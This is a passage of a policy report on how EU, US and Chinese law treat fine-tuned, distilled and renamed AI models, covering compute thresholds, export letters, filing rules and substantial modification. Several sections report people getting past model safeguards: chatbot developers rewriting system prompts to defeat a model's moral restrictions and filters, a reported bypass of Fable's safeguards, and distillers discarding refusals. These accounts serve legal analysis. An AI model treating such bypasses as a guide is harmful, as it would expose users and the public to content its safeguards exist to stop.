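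Under New York's original Act, the distilled student model is a frontier model, but the company has no duties until it has spent more than $100 million. It would have to train 16 such students, at $6.3 million each, to pass that threshold.

The two states' current definitions don't mention the compute used to generate training data. One could argue that this compute counts toward training the student model, but including it would bring the total to only about half of 10^26.

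The EU total includes the compute used to generate the text, which is more than four times the compute used to train the student on it, because the teacher is so much larger. If the company had found the same 10 trillion tokens in a public dataset, the model would be identical, but its EU total would be only 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The company could apparently also get below the threshold by publishing the text it had generated, though that would give the text to its competitors.

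The calculation would also be hard to do accurately, because a company that buys the teacher's answers over the internet probably doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has. It would have to guess the largest number in the calculation, so its estimate could easily fall outside the Commission's 30% margin of error.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. Moonshot, for example,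 allegedly used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to the scale on which the Chinese companies use it, to the breach of the American companies' terms of use, and to what they describe as its central role in the Chinese companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The states' measure of training compute is open to the same objection, because it leaves out the compute used to produce that data.

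The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that this is not an allegation that the government directed them. Some of the advisory's details need caution, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither came out until later in 2025.

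China rejected the accusations the next day. Its foreign ministry urged the US not to make "unfounded accusations or smears", according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. In a translated reply, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, China's commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies on these grounds, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Their article, in the state-run Global Times, also objected that the advisory provided no evidence. The ministry had taken a similar position in July, when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. It denied the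 distillation and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Even if the accusations are true, distillation on this scale adds little to a compute total. In an earlier complaint, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the answers would total about 16 billion tokens. Training a single student with 32 billion parameters in use on all of them would take about 3 × 10^21 operations, or 0.003% of the threshold in California and New York. If the teacher had a trillion parameters, generating the answers would take another 3.2 × 10^22 operations. The EU total includes both,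 so it would rise by about 0.35% of the systemic-risk threshold.

Whether such a student model is a frontier model in California or New York therefore depends almost entirely on the rest of its training. A Chinese company that uses more than 10^26 operations of its own is covered if it releases the model in either state, like any other developer. A company that stays below that figure has no duties under either law, however much its model learned from Claude or GPT.

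### Whether lineage should count

The argument for counting lineage (which models a model learned from) is that training compute is supposed to indicate what a model can do, and distillation makes it a less reliable indicator. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory describes much shorter development times and lower costs for companies that distill on a large scale. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, attributing part of the rapid progress of Chinese models to distillation. If a student has most of a frontier model's dangerous abilities, a law about catastrophic risk ought to cover it for the same reasons it covers the teacher.

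The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping large-scale distillation, argued in the complaint reported by Fox News that models built this way were unlikely to keep those safeguards. That is plausible, because someone who collects a teacher's answers can discard every refusal before training the student. But a developer that trains a model without a teacher can also leave out safeguards, so the risk is mainly a reason to test capable models, whatever their origin.

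Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would be a poor way to account for distillation, because even a tiny model trained on a single page written by a frontier model would total more than 10^26 operations. New York's original approach was better. It gave the student the teacher's legal status only if the student was similarly capable and its training met a $5 million cost threshold. Because that threshold applied to the student's whole training run, not just the part that used the teacher's outputs, the law could also have covered a model trained mostly on ordinary text and then improved with a few billion tokens from a teacher. Those tokens add very little to the total under the EU's calculation.

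Yet New York's approach required facts that are hard to establish. Applying it would have meant showing that the teacher had passed both main thresholds, but developers often keep their training compute secret. It would also have meant showing that the student's training used the teacher's outputs. The internet is full of AI-written text, so almost any new model has learned a little from earlier ones, and a developer that broke a rival's terms of use to get its data has an obvious reason not to disclose it. Finally, a regulator would have had to test the student's capabilities to decide whether they were "similar or equivalent". If it can do that reliably, it could apply the law to any model that does well enough on the tests, regardless of the model's origin.

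The problem might also shrink. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection and blocking would make it harder for outsiders to keep improving their student models, but would not affect companies that distill their own frontier models. New York's original clause would mostly have covered those companies, which already know which teacher model they used and how much compute went into it.

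## US federal rules: compute thresholds, export controls and models identified by name

The US federal government has no general rule for when a changed AI model becomes a new one. Since 2023 it has identified the models that concern it by training compute, by performance on a classified test of hacking ability and, in June 2026, by name. The June 2026 order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide within hours, but its reported wording does not make clear whether it would also have covered a retrained successor.

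### The reporting threshold of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to tell the government how they planned to train their most powerful models, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set more detailed conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the figure that California and New York later used. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

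The order had no rule for counting the compute of a fine-tuned model. Suppose company A trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and company B fine-tuned a copy with 10^21. On a literal reading of the order, B's copy was also a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the duty fell on companies "developing" such models, and the order did not specify whether fine-tuning was developing, or whether only B's own compute counted toward the threshold.

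The biological threshold was also unclear for models trained in stages. If a developer trained a general model on text with 10^25 operations and then on DNA sequences with 2 × 10^23, the second stage alone would exceed the 10^23 threshold. But it would make up only about 2% of the total, so it would be odd to describe the whole model as trained primarily on biological data.

The drafters knew that modifications could be dangerous. Their definition of the models of concern included those that could easily be modified to perform dangerous tasks, even if the developer had added safeguards. They also asked for a study of the risks of fine-tuning open-weight models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised the detailed conditions.

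### The 2025 export rule on model weights

A week earlier, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had issued a rule that would require a licence to send certain model weights abroad. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The compute threshold was again 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule did not control weights freely available to the public.

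The open-weight exemption also affected closed models. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would not control a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would need no licence, even though it was well above the basic threshold. An unchanged closed model could therefore become exempt because a competitor had released a better open-weight model. If the closed model's developer then trained it further, to a total of 4.5 × 10^26 operations, this exemption would no longer apply.

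A company could also download a published model, train it further and keep the result private. Because the new weights would be unpublished, the company would need another reason why the rule didn't apply, and the comparison with the best published model would often provide one. If the company started from an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and added 10^25, its total would still be far below 4 × 10^26. The comparison would help less if the company started from the best open-weight model, since any further training would take the total above that model's.

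Fine-tuning made little difference to whether weights were controlled. The rule covered weights produced in foreign data centres that ran on US-controlled computing equipment, and a note specified that this included weights fine-tuned, quantised or otherwise modified after the original training, with no minimum amount of change. Export controls apply to the item, so whoever sends it abroad needs the licence. BIS therefore didn't have to decide whether a quantised copy was a new model, or which of two companies counted as its developer.

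The rule did contain a percentage for fine-tuning. BIS planned to approve certain data-centre operators to receive large numbers of advanced chips. These operators would need permission to train a controlled model outside the United States and 18 partner countries and territories, or for a customer headquartered outside them. They could fine-tune one without permission if this took no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 10^26. The percentage resembles the EU's one-third test, but exceeding it meant that an operator needed permission, not that it became the provider of a new model.

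The conditions for these operators expressly allowed access to models through an API and did not prevent anyone from deliberately publishing weights. A developer that could not send its weights privately to a company in a restricted country could therefore have published them for everyone. This is consistent with US export rules, which generally exempt published information.

Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

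### The classified test in the June 2026 order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 abandoned compute as the measure. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model qualifies after consulting other officials.

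The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government then helps choose those partners. The order states that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The order does not mention fine-tuned or otherwise derived models. In principle, a capability test can easily cover them, because each version can be tested as a new case. A small company could fine-tune an existing model for hacking and push it over the capability threshold with so little compute that the change would hardly matter under a compute rule. But someone has to submit the new version for testing, and the order doesn't specify how much an approved model can change before its developer should submit it again. Developers also can't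 run the classified benchmark themselves to check whether an update has crossed the threshold.

The framework might resolve some of these questions. The administration reportedly finalised it in early August but declined to make it public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Ten days after the administration signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter concerned Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Another company had reported a way around Fable's safeguards that could give users access to its hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the weaknesses this method exposed minor and said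 that other public models could find them too (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to have a licence to send the models abroad, move them between or within foreign countries, or release them to a foreign person in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

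According to Harvard Law Review, the government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. The department identified the models by name in the letter, which the Review quotes as covering "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The department cited powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, and its concern was evidently hacking ability. The reported text sets no compute figure or test score that another developer could use to judge whether its own model might be treated the same way.

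It is less clear whether the letter covered later versions. One sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), requires a licence for "the Mythos or Fable models", without version numbers. This reads more naturally as a reference to the two models named in full, though taken alone it could include a future Fable 6. The accounts by Harvard Law Review, Mayer Brown and HEAL Security mention no clause on successors, fine-tuned versions or distilled models.

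Copies altered by outsiders were hardly an issue, because Anthropic had kept the weights on its own servers. Distillation was more relevant. Harvard Law Review suggests that the department might justify controlling access on the ground that a foreign company could train its own model on Fable's answers. That argument would support restricting Fable, but a model that a foreign company had already trained on its answers would not be one of the two named in the letter.

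The two names may refer to a single model in the engineering sense. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. If both came from one pre-training run, the European Commission would count them as one model. Lutnick still treated them separately. A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected organisations but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By using product names, he could distinguish a version for vetted users from one for the general public, which he could not easily have done with a rule about weights.

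Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to restore access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the decision came after the company had added safeguards. DW reported that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. Anthropic waited for permission rather than relaunching the altered products as new models not covered by the letter, which suggests that it did not think better safeguards alone would have freed it from the licence requirement.

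### What exactly the department controlled

Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The difference affects who needs a licence, because a control on the weights would mainly have restricted Anthropic's foreign employees, as customers never receive the weights. The department instead treated sending a prompt and getting an answer as a release of the model, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

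Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that some individual outputs are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use a cyberweapon. On that theory, the same exploit code would need a licence whether it came from Fable, a renamed successor or a competitor's model. But Harvard Law Review objects that the letter did not refer to individual outputs or specify which controlled items they would help someone build.

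### Naming a model or defining a class

Suppose a closed model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, more than it would take to match any published model, and scores above the government's threshold for hacking ability. The table compares the legal effect of the developer's changes under a letter that names the model, the 2025 export rule, and the capability test in the June 2026 order.

| Change | Named in a letter | 2025 export rule | Capability test |
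| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New name, same weights | Probably still covered | Still covered | Still covered |
| Further training, new version number | Unclear | Still covered | Depends on a new test |
| Further training that removes the hacking ability, same name | Covered until the department withdraws the letter | Still covered | No longer covered |
| Small student, trained from random weights with 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it scores high enough |

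Naming the model let Anthropic know at once that the letter applied, without estimating the model's compute or waiting for a test result. It also let the department act without first writing a general rule. Anthropic could not easily have avoided the letter by changing only the name, because export regulations also prohibit actions meant to evade them. But if it had trained Fable 5 for another month and released it as Fable 6, it could have argued that this was a different model, and the letter apparently contained no test for deciding whether it was.

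The department could have replied with another letter the same day, which makes the gap less serious for the government, but a developer can't tell in advance whether its next release will be allowed. Mayer Brown reports that on the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer limited a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Controlling models by name also leaves out equally capable models from other companies. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the worrying capability was unique to one model, and whether the department had judged all models, including open-weight ones, by the same standard. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. In July the head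 of BIS told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

A control on named models can be a first step towards a control on a class of models. Private letters of this kind often come before broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model a concern and publish a control based on them, which developers could then check their own models against. But BIS would have to choose between a compute figure, which reveals little about a modification that takes little compute, and a capability threshold, which it would have to apply again whenever a model changed.

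## China: filing a model or registering an application built on one

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public, and the rules don't depend on training compute. A company that offers its own model to the public files the service with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company whose app directly calls a model that someone has already filed only has to register the app with a local office. Official notices don't specify how much a company can fine-tune a filed model before it has to file rather than register, though at least one practitioners' guide puts the line at a "significant" modification.

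### Who has to file

The duty to file comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China, but not research or a company's internal use, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) explained. According to the Library of Congress (2023), Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities".

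The official list of examples for that condition includes chat rooms, short videos, livestreams and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one). Wang and Yang, in *AI Compliance in Practice*, advise companies to read the condition broadly, because almost any information service for the public might qualify.

Under the Guangzhou industry bureau's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration*, a company submits a full filing to the provincial office, which passes it to the CAC in Beijing. The CAC then publishes the service's number. Local offices handle registrations themselves.

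Separate rules from January 2023 cover "deep synthesis", which includes software that generates text, voices, images or virtual characters. According to *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), if such a service meets the public-opinion condition, both the company running it and the companies supplying its technology, called "technical supporters", must file their algorithms.

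### How many services companies have filed

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). The earlier totals below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

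| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In 2025, new filings outnumbered new registrations, 446 to 330. In the first ten months of 2026, registrations were slightly ahead, 520 to 497, and in September and October alone they led by 224 to 133. A growing share of new products therefore seems to use models that somebody has already filed.

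Neither column counts models in the engineering sense. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for services that run on phones from seven manufacturers, including Apple, Huawei and Samsung. *Seven Phone AI Models Complete Filing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that Apple's entry is for "Apple Intelligence", but that Alibaba said its Qwen model would provide some of that service's abilities. The same model can therefore be behind several entries, and an entry can cover a service that uses more than one model.

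The system makes it fairly easy to find out who is responsible for a service. A generative AI app must display the name and number of the filed or registered model it uses, either in a prominent place or on its product page. Users of a registered app therefore shouldn't have to guess which model it is built on, as users of Cursor's Composer 2 did. Since 9 November 2026, companies and the public have also been able to look up filings for generative AI, algorithms and deep synthesis in a single online system, which the CAC announced in its *Notice on the Launch of the Filing System for New Internet Technologies* (2026).

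### Fine-tuning a filed or open-weight model

The CAC reserves registration for applications that directly call a filed model's capabilities, through an API or by other means. Sabio writes in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* that registration is likely to be enough for a foreign company whose product does this. But a company that has fine-tuned a filed model is no longer calling quite the same model.

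The most direct advice on whether to file or register comes from a commercial guide, Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System*, updated in May 2026. Its first step directs a company to the full filing if the company developed the underlying model or "significantly" modified it, which includes redeveloping someone else's foundation model. This is a consultant's reading, not an official rule, and the guide doesn't quantify "significantly".

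Suppose a company runs a public homework app that sends each question to a filed model through an API, with a system prompt telling the model to explain its steps. Registration clearly fits this case. A year later, the company downloads the model's open weights, fine-tunes them on a million worked answers and runs the result on its own servers. The app no longer calls the service that the original developer filed, so a new filing seems safer, even though the fine-tuning may have used less than a thousandth of the original compute. In the EU, that amount would be far below the one-third threshold.

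The question is harder if the company fine-tunes the model through the developer's API or runs an exact copy of the open weights itself. In the first case, it would still be calling a model run by the company that filed, but the filing may not describe the customised version. As an example of the second, Li and Xu's *Legal Issues When Deploying or Using DeepSeek and Other Large Models* mentions Zhejiang University as one of many institutions that run DeepSeek's models locally. If an institution used such a copy to serve the public, one could argue that it was calling a filed model "by other means". But the company that filed would not control the copy and might not know it existed.

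Registration doesn't help an app if nobody has filed its underlying model, which is the usual problem with American models. In July 2023, shortly before the interim measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. It told developers that they lacked the permits required in China, according to *Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment for Generative AI Services* (Xie and Zhao, 2023).

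### Changes to a service already on file

Article 17 also requires companies to file changes and cancellations, Xie and Zhao note, but it doesn't specify how large a change must be to require a filing. The contents of an algorithm filing offer some guidance. According to the Guangzhou guide, they include the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. Moving a chatbot from customer service into medicine would change at least the field of application. A round of reinforcement learning might affect only the self-assessment, which could become badly out of date.

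The CAC recorded a change to only one filed service in September and October 2026, although companies had filed 1,112 services by the end of August. AI developers update their models far more often than this rate would suggest, so either routine updates don't require a change filing or companies are not making required filings. The first seems more likely, but the published figures don't rule out the second.

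Apple, for example, did put a change through the system. A 9 November headline listed with Yicai's *133 Generative AI Services Added in September and October* (2026) reported that Apple had added tablets and laptops to its filing for Apple Intelligence. Putting the same software on another device need not alter any weights, but it does alter the service, which is what Apple had filed.

### The AlienChat case

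Filing establishes who runs a service, but Chinese courts have had to decide separately who is responsible for its output. In the best-known case, the two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot, received prison sentences because it produced obscene conversations. A Shanghai appeal court upheld the sentences on 3 December 2026.

The developers began work in May 2023 and launched the app that June without training a language model of their own. According to the trial judgment, as described in the Yangtze Evening Post's *Appeal Verdict in China's First AI Service Provider Obscenity Case* (2026), they connected the app to a foreign model and wrote and revised system prompts that overcame its moral restrictions. They also ranked the most popular characters and rewarded the users who created them. The app attracted about 116,000 registered users, of whom about 24,000 paid, and took in more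 than 3.6 million yuan in membership fees. Examiners sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of the chats, or 29%, as obscene.

Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that the developers had connected the foreign model without a security assessment or registration. However, they were convicted over obscene material, not for failing to file.

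The authorities disagreed about which crime this was. Police detained one of the developers on suspicion of *producing* obscene material for profit, but prosecutors charged him with *disseminating* it. In September 2025 the Xuhui District Court convicted both developers of producing it and sentenced one to four years and the other to 18 months. On appeal, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" but kept the sentences, according to the defendants' relatives (Liu 2026, *Appeal Verdict in China's First Obscenity Case against AI Developers*).

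The wording matters because no person wrote the obscene replies. The foreign company's model generated them in response to what users typed. If the developers only disseminated the replies, someone or something else produced them. The district court treated the developers as producers, largely because their system prompts had made it possible for the model to keep giving obscene answers. At the first appeal hearing, in January 2026, the judges adjourned to consider whether experts should explain the technology. News reports of the final verdict included the changed offence but not the appeal court's reasons, so it is unclear how far the judges accepted the district court's account of the prompts.

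The district court found that the developers had trained the app into a tool for producing pornography, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The court focused on how they had changed the app's output. A rule based on training compute would have counted their change as zero, because writing a system prompt does not train the model in the engineering sense.

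Sun and colleagues read the case as placing the fault with the system's developer and not with the underlying model. That reading fits the reasoning about prompts but goes slightly further than the reported facts. The court convicted the people who built the app, which doesn't by itself clear anyone else, and news reports mention no ruling on the foreign company that made the model.

### A similar ruling in Yuyao

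A second case gives a fuller explanation of why an app's developers can count as the makers of its output. Six people, led by a former AI programmer at a large games company, built a service that produced sexual chats and images, and launched it on an overseas platform in January 2025. It generated more than 370,000 still images but earned only about $24,000. A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, sentenced the six to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. None appealed, according to Legal Daily's *Developers Jailed for "Training" an AI Model to Output Obscene Images* (2026).

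The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over what the model produced. One of the judges added that a generative model normally comes with safety filters and is not in itself a criminal tool, but the defendants had turned it into one, mainly by rewriting system prompts and bypassing those filters.

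Control over the output is a broader test than changing the weights, since it can apply equally to a prompt, a fine-tuned model or an attached tool. But both cases involved people who had deliberately defeated a model's safeguards to make money. Neither shows what would happen to a company that accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, which would be a much closer question. According to Zhang (2026), in *Programmer Jailed for Making Obscene Material with an AI Model*, the Supreme People's Court's opinion on AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026, confirms that using AI to make, sell or spread obscene material can be a crime. As Zhang summarises it, that provision doesn't divide responsibility between the developer of a model and the developer of an app.

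### Weights that nobody offers as a service

The interim measures apply to services, so a developer that only publishes a model's weights probably has nothing to file under them. The duty more likely falls on whoever uses the weights to offer a service to the public in China. The final text treats a company as a provider if it offers generation through a programming interface "or other means". Reading that phrase to cover a downloadable file would be a stretch, because the weights generate nothing until someone runs them.

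Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes an open-weight model, someone else removes its safeguards and uploads the altered copy, and 10,000 people download it to use at home. If none of them offers it to the public, there is no service to file and no filing number to display, however dangerous the copy is. The same is true of a model that a company trains and uses only internally. California's SB 53 would require a report from the laboratory when it released the original weights, if it had used enough compute. China's system has no equivalent requirement, though other Chinese laws, including criminal law, still apply to what people do with the copy.

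New legislation could eventually close this gap. The news site ifeng reported that China's economic planning agency promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The 2023 measures remain in force, and on 20 November the CAC still cited them as the basis for its filings.

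## Substantial modification: AI systems, medical devices and product liability

The Chinese courts judged two groups of app developers by what their changes did rather than by how much training they took. Similarly, under EU product law, a company that changes a product's performance, purpose or risks enough can become its manufacturer, however little work the change involved. The AI Act applies a version of this test to high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help to diagnose patients. A new directive, which applies to products released after 9 December 2026, extends the test to liability for harm caused by software. A company that modifies a model using far too little compute to become the modified model's provider can therefore still be responsible for the product it builds.

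### The Blue Guide's test for a new product

The Commission borrowed only part of the product-law test for its rule on downstream modifiers. The full version is in the 2022 edition of the European Commission's Blue Guide. A changed product counts as new if it meets all of these conditions:

- the change modifies the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
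- the nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased;
- someone makes the changed product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that too.

Whoever made the change then has the duties of an original manufacturer, including preparing technical documentation and declaring that the product meets EU rules. They don't have to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect, but they must show which aspects those are.

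Repairs don't make a product new, even if a replacement part works better than the old one because technology has improved. The Commission treats software updates as maintenance too, unless they might affect whether the product complies with the rules. An update that stops an infusion pump's software from crashing would normally be maintenance, but one that lets the pump set the dose could make it a new product if the manufacturer hadn't foreseen that change in its risk assessment.

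The Commission's test for people who modify general-purpose models lacks the condition about risk. The Blue Guide gives some support to the trade group BSA's view that only an *increase* in risk should count, because under the guide a change that only makes a product safer would not normally make it new. The guide is stricter about rebranding, and says that a modified product sold under a name other than the original manufacturer's should count as new in any case.

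The guide isn't binding, but the EU's new machinery regulation will turn a similar definition into law from January 2027 (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). The Commission plans to review the legislation that the guide explains (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so the test may change.

### High-risk AI systems

An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if its provider intends it for certain uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. These duties start in late 2027 or in 2028, depending on the type of system, under the July 2026 amendments summarised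 in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Article 3(23) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a change, made after release, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment.

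Unlike the Blue Guide, this definition doesn't require the risk to increase. On a literal reading, retraining that made a system more accurate could "affect" its compliance with the accuracy requirement. Schnurr describes the definition as neutral about whether risk rises or falls, since a modification could take a system out of the high-risk category.

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together these changes are probably substantial, but smaller ones are harder to classify:

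- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, not only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the system on the last 12 months of applications, which slightly shifts the results for different groups of people.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version.

Changing the cut-off involves no training, but it changes who gets an interview. If the vendor's upgrade came from the same pre-training run as the earlier version, the Commission would count the two as one model. Putting the upgrade into the recruitment system could still be a substantial modification of that system under the Act.

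### Three ways to become the provider

Another company can also take over the provider's duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists three ways in which a distributor, importer, user or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
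- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

None of these depends on compute, and a company can put a new name on a system without changing it. The rule on intended purpose expressly covers general-purpose systems such as chatbots. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company connects its software to a chatbot through an API and uses a prompt template to rank job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing any weights.

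The company that first released the system then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving targeted access for testing. The original company doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could perhaps do this with one sentence in its terms of use, though Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't settle what form the restriction must take or whether technical safeguards must back it up.

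A system's purpose can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a company gives all its employees a general assistant, and HR staff start using it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. Schnurr finds it unclear when this would make the company a provider. If the threshold were low, many ordinary users of chatbots would have to carry out conformity assessments. AI agents make the question harder, because an agent might perform a high-risk task as one step in a larger job that nobody considered high-risk.

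### Changes planned in advance

A provider can keep an update from counting as a substantial modification by planning for it at the start. Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The exemption doesn't cover changes that go beyond those limits.

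American regulators have more experience with this idea. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses "predetermined change control plans", which let manufacturers of medical devices change their products within agreed parameters, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A plan for an AI device describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

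An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff, including those who aren't ultrasound specialists, take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications, almost three years before Congress authorised such plans by statute. Under a plan like this, a manufacturer might retrain its software on more scans and release the new version if it passed tests chosen beforehand. But it couldn't use the plan to turn software that helps users take images into software that diagnoses heart failure, because that would be a new intended use.

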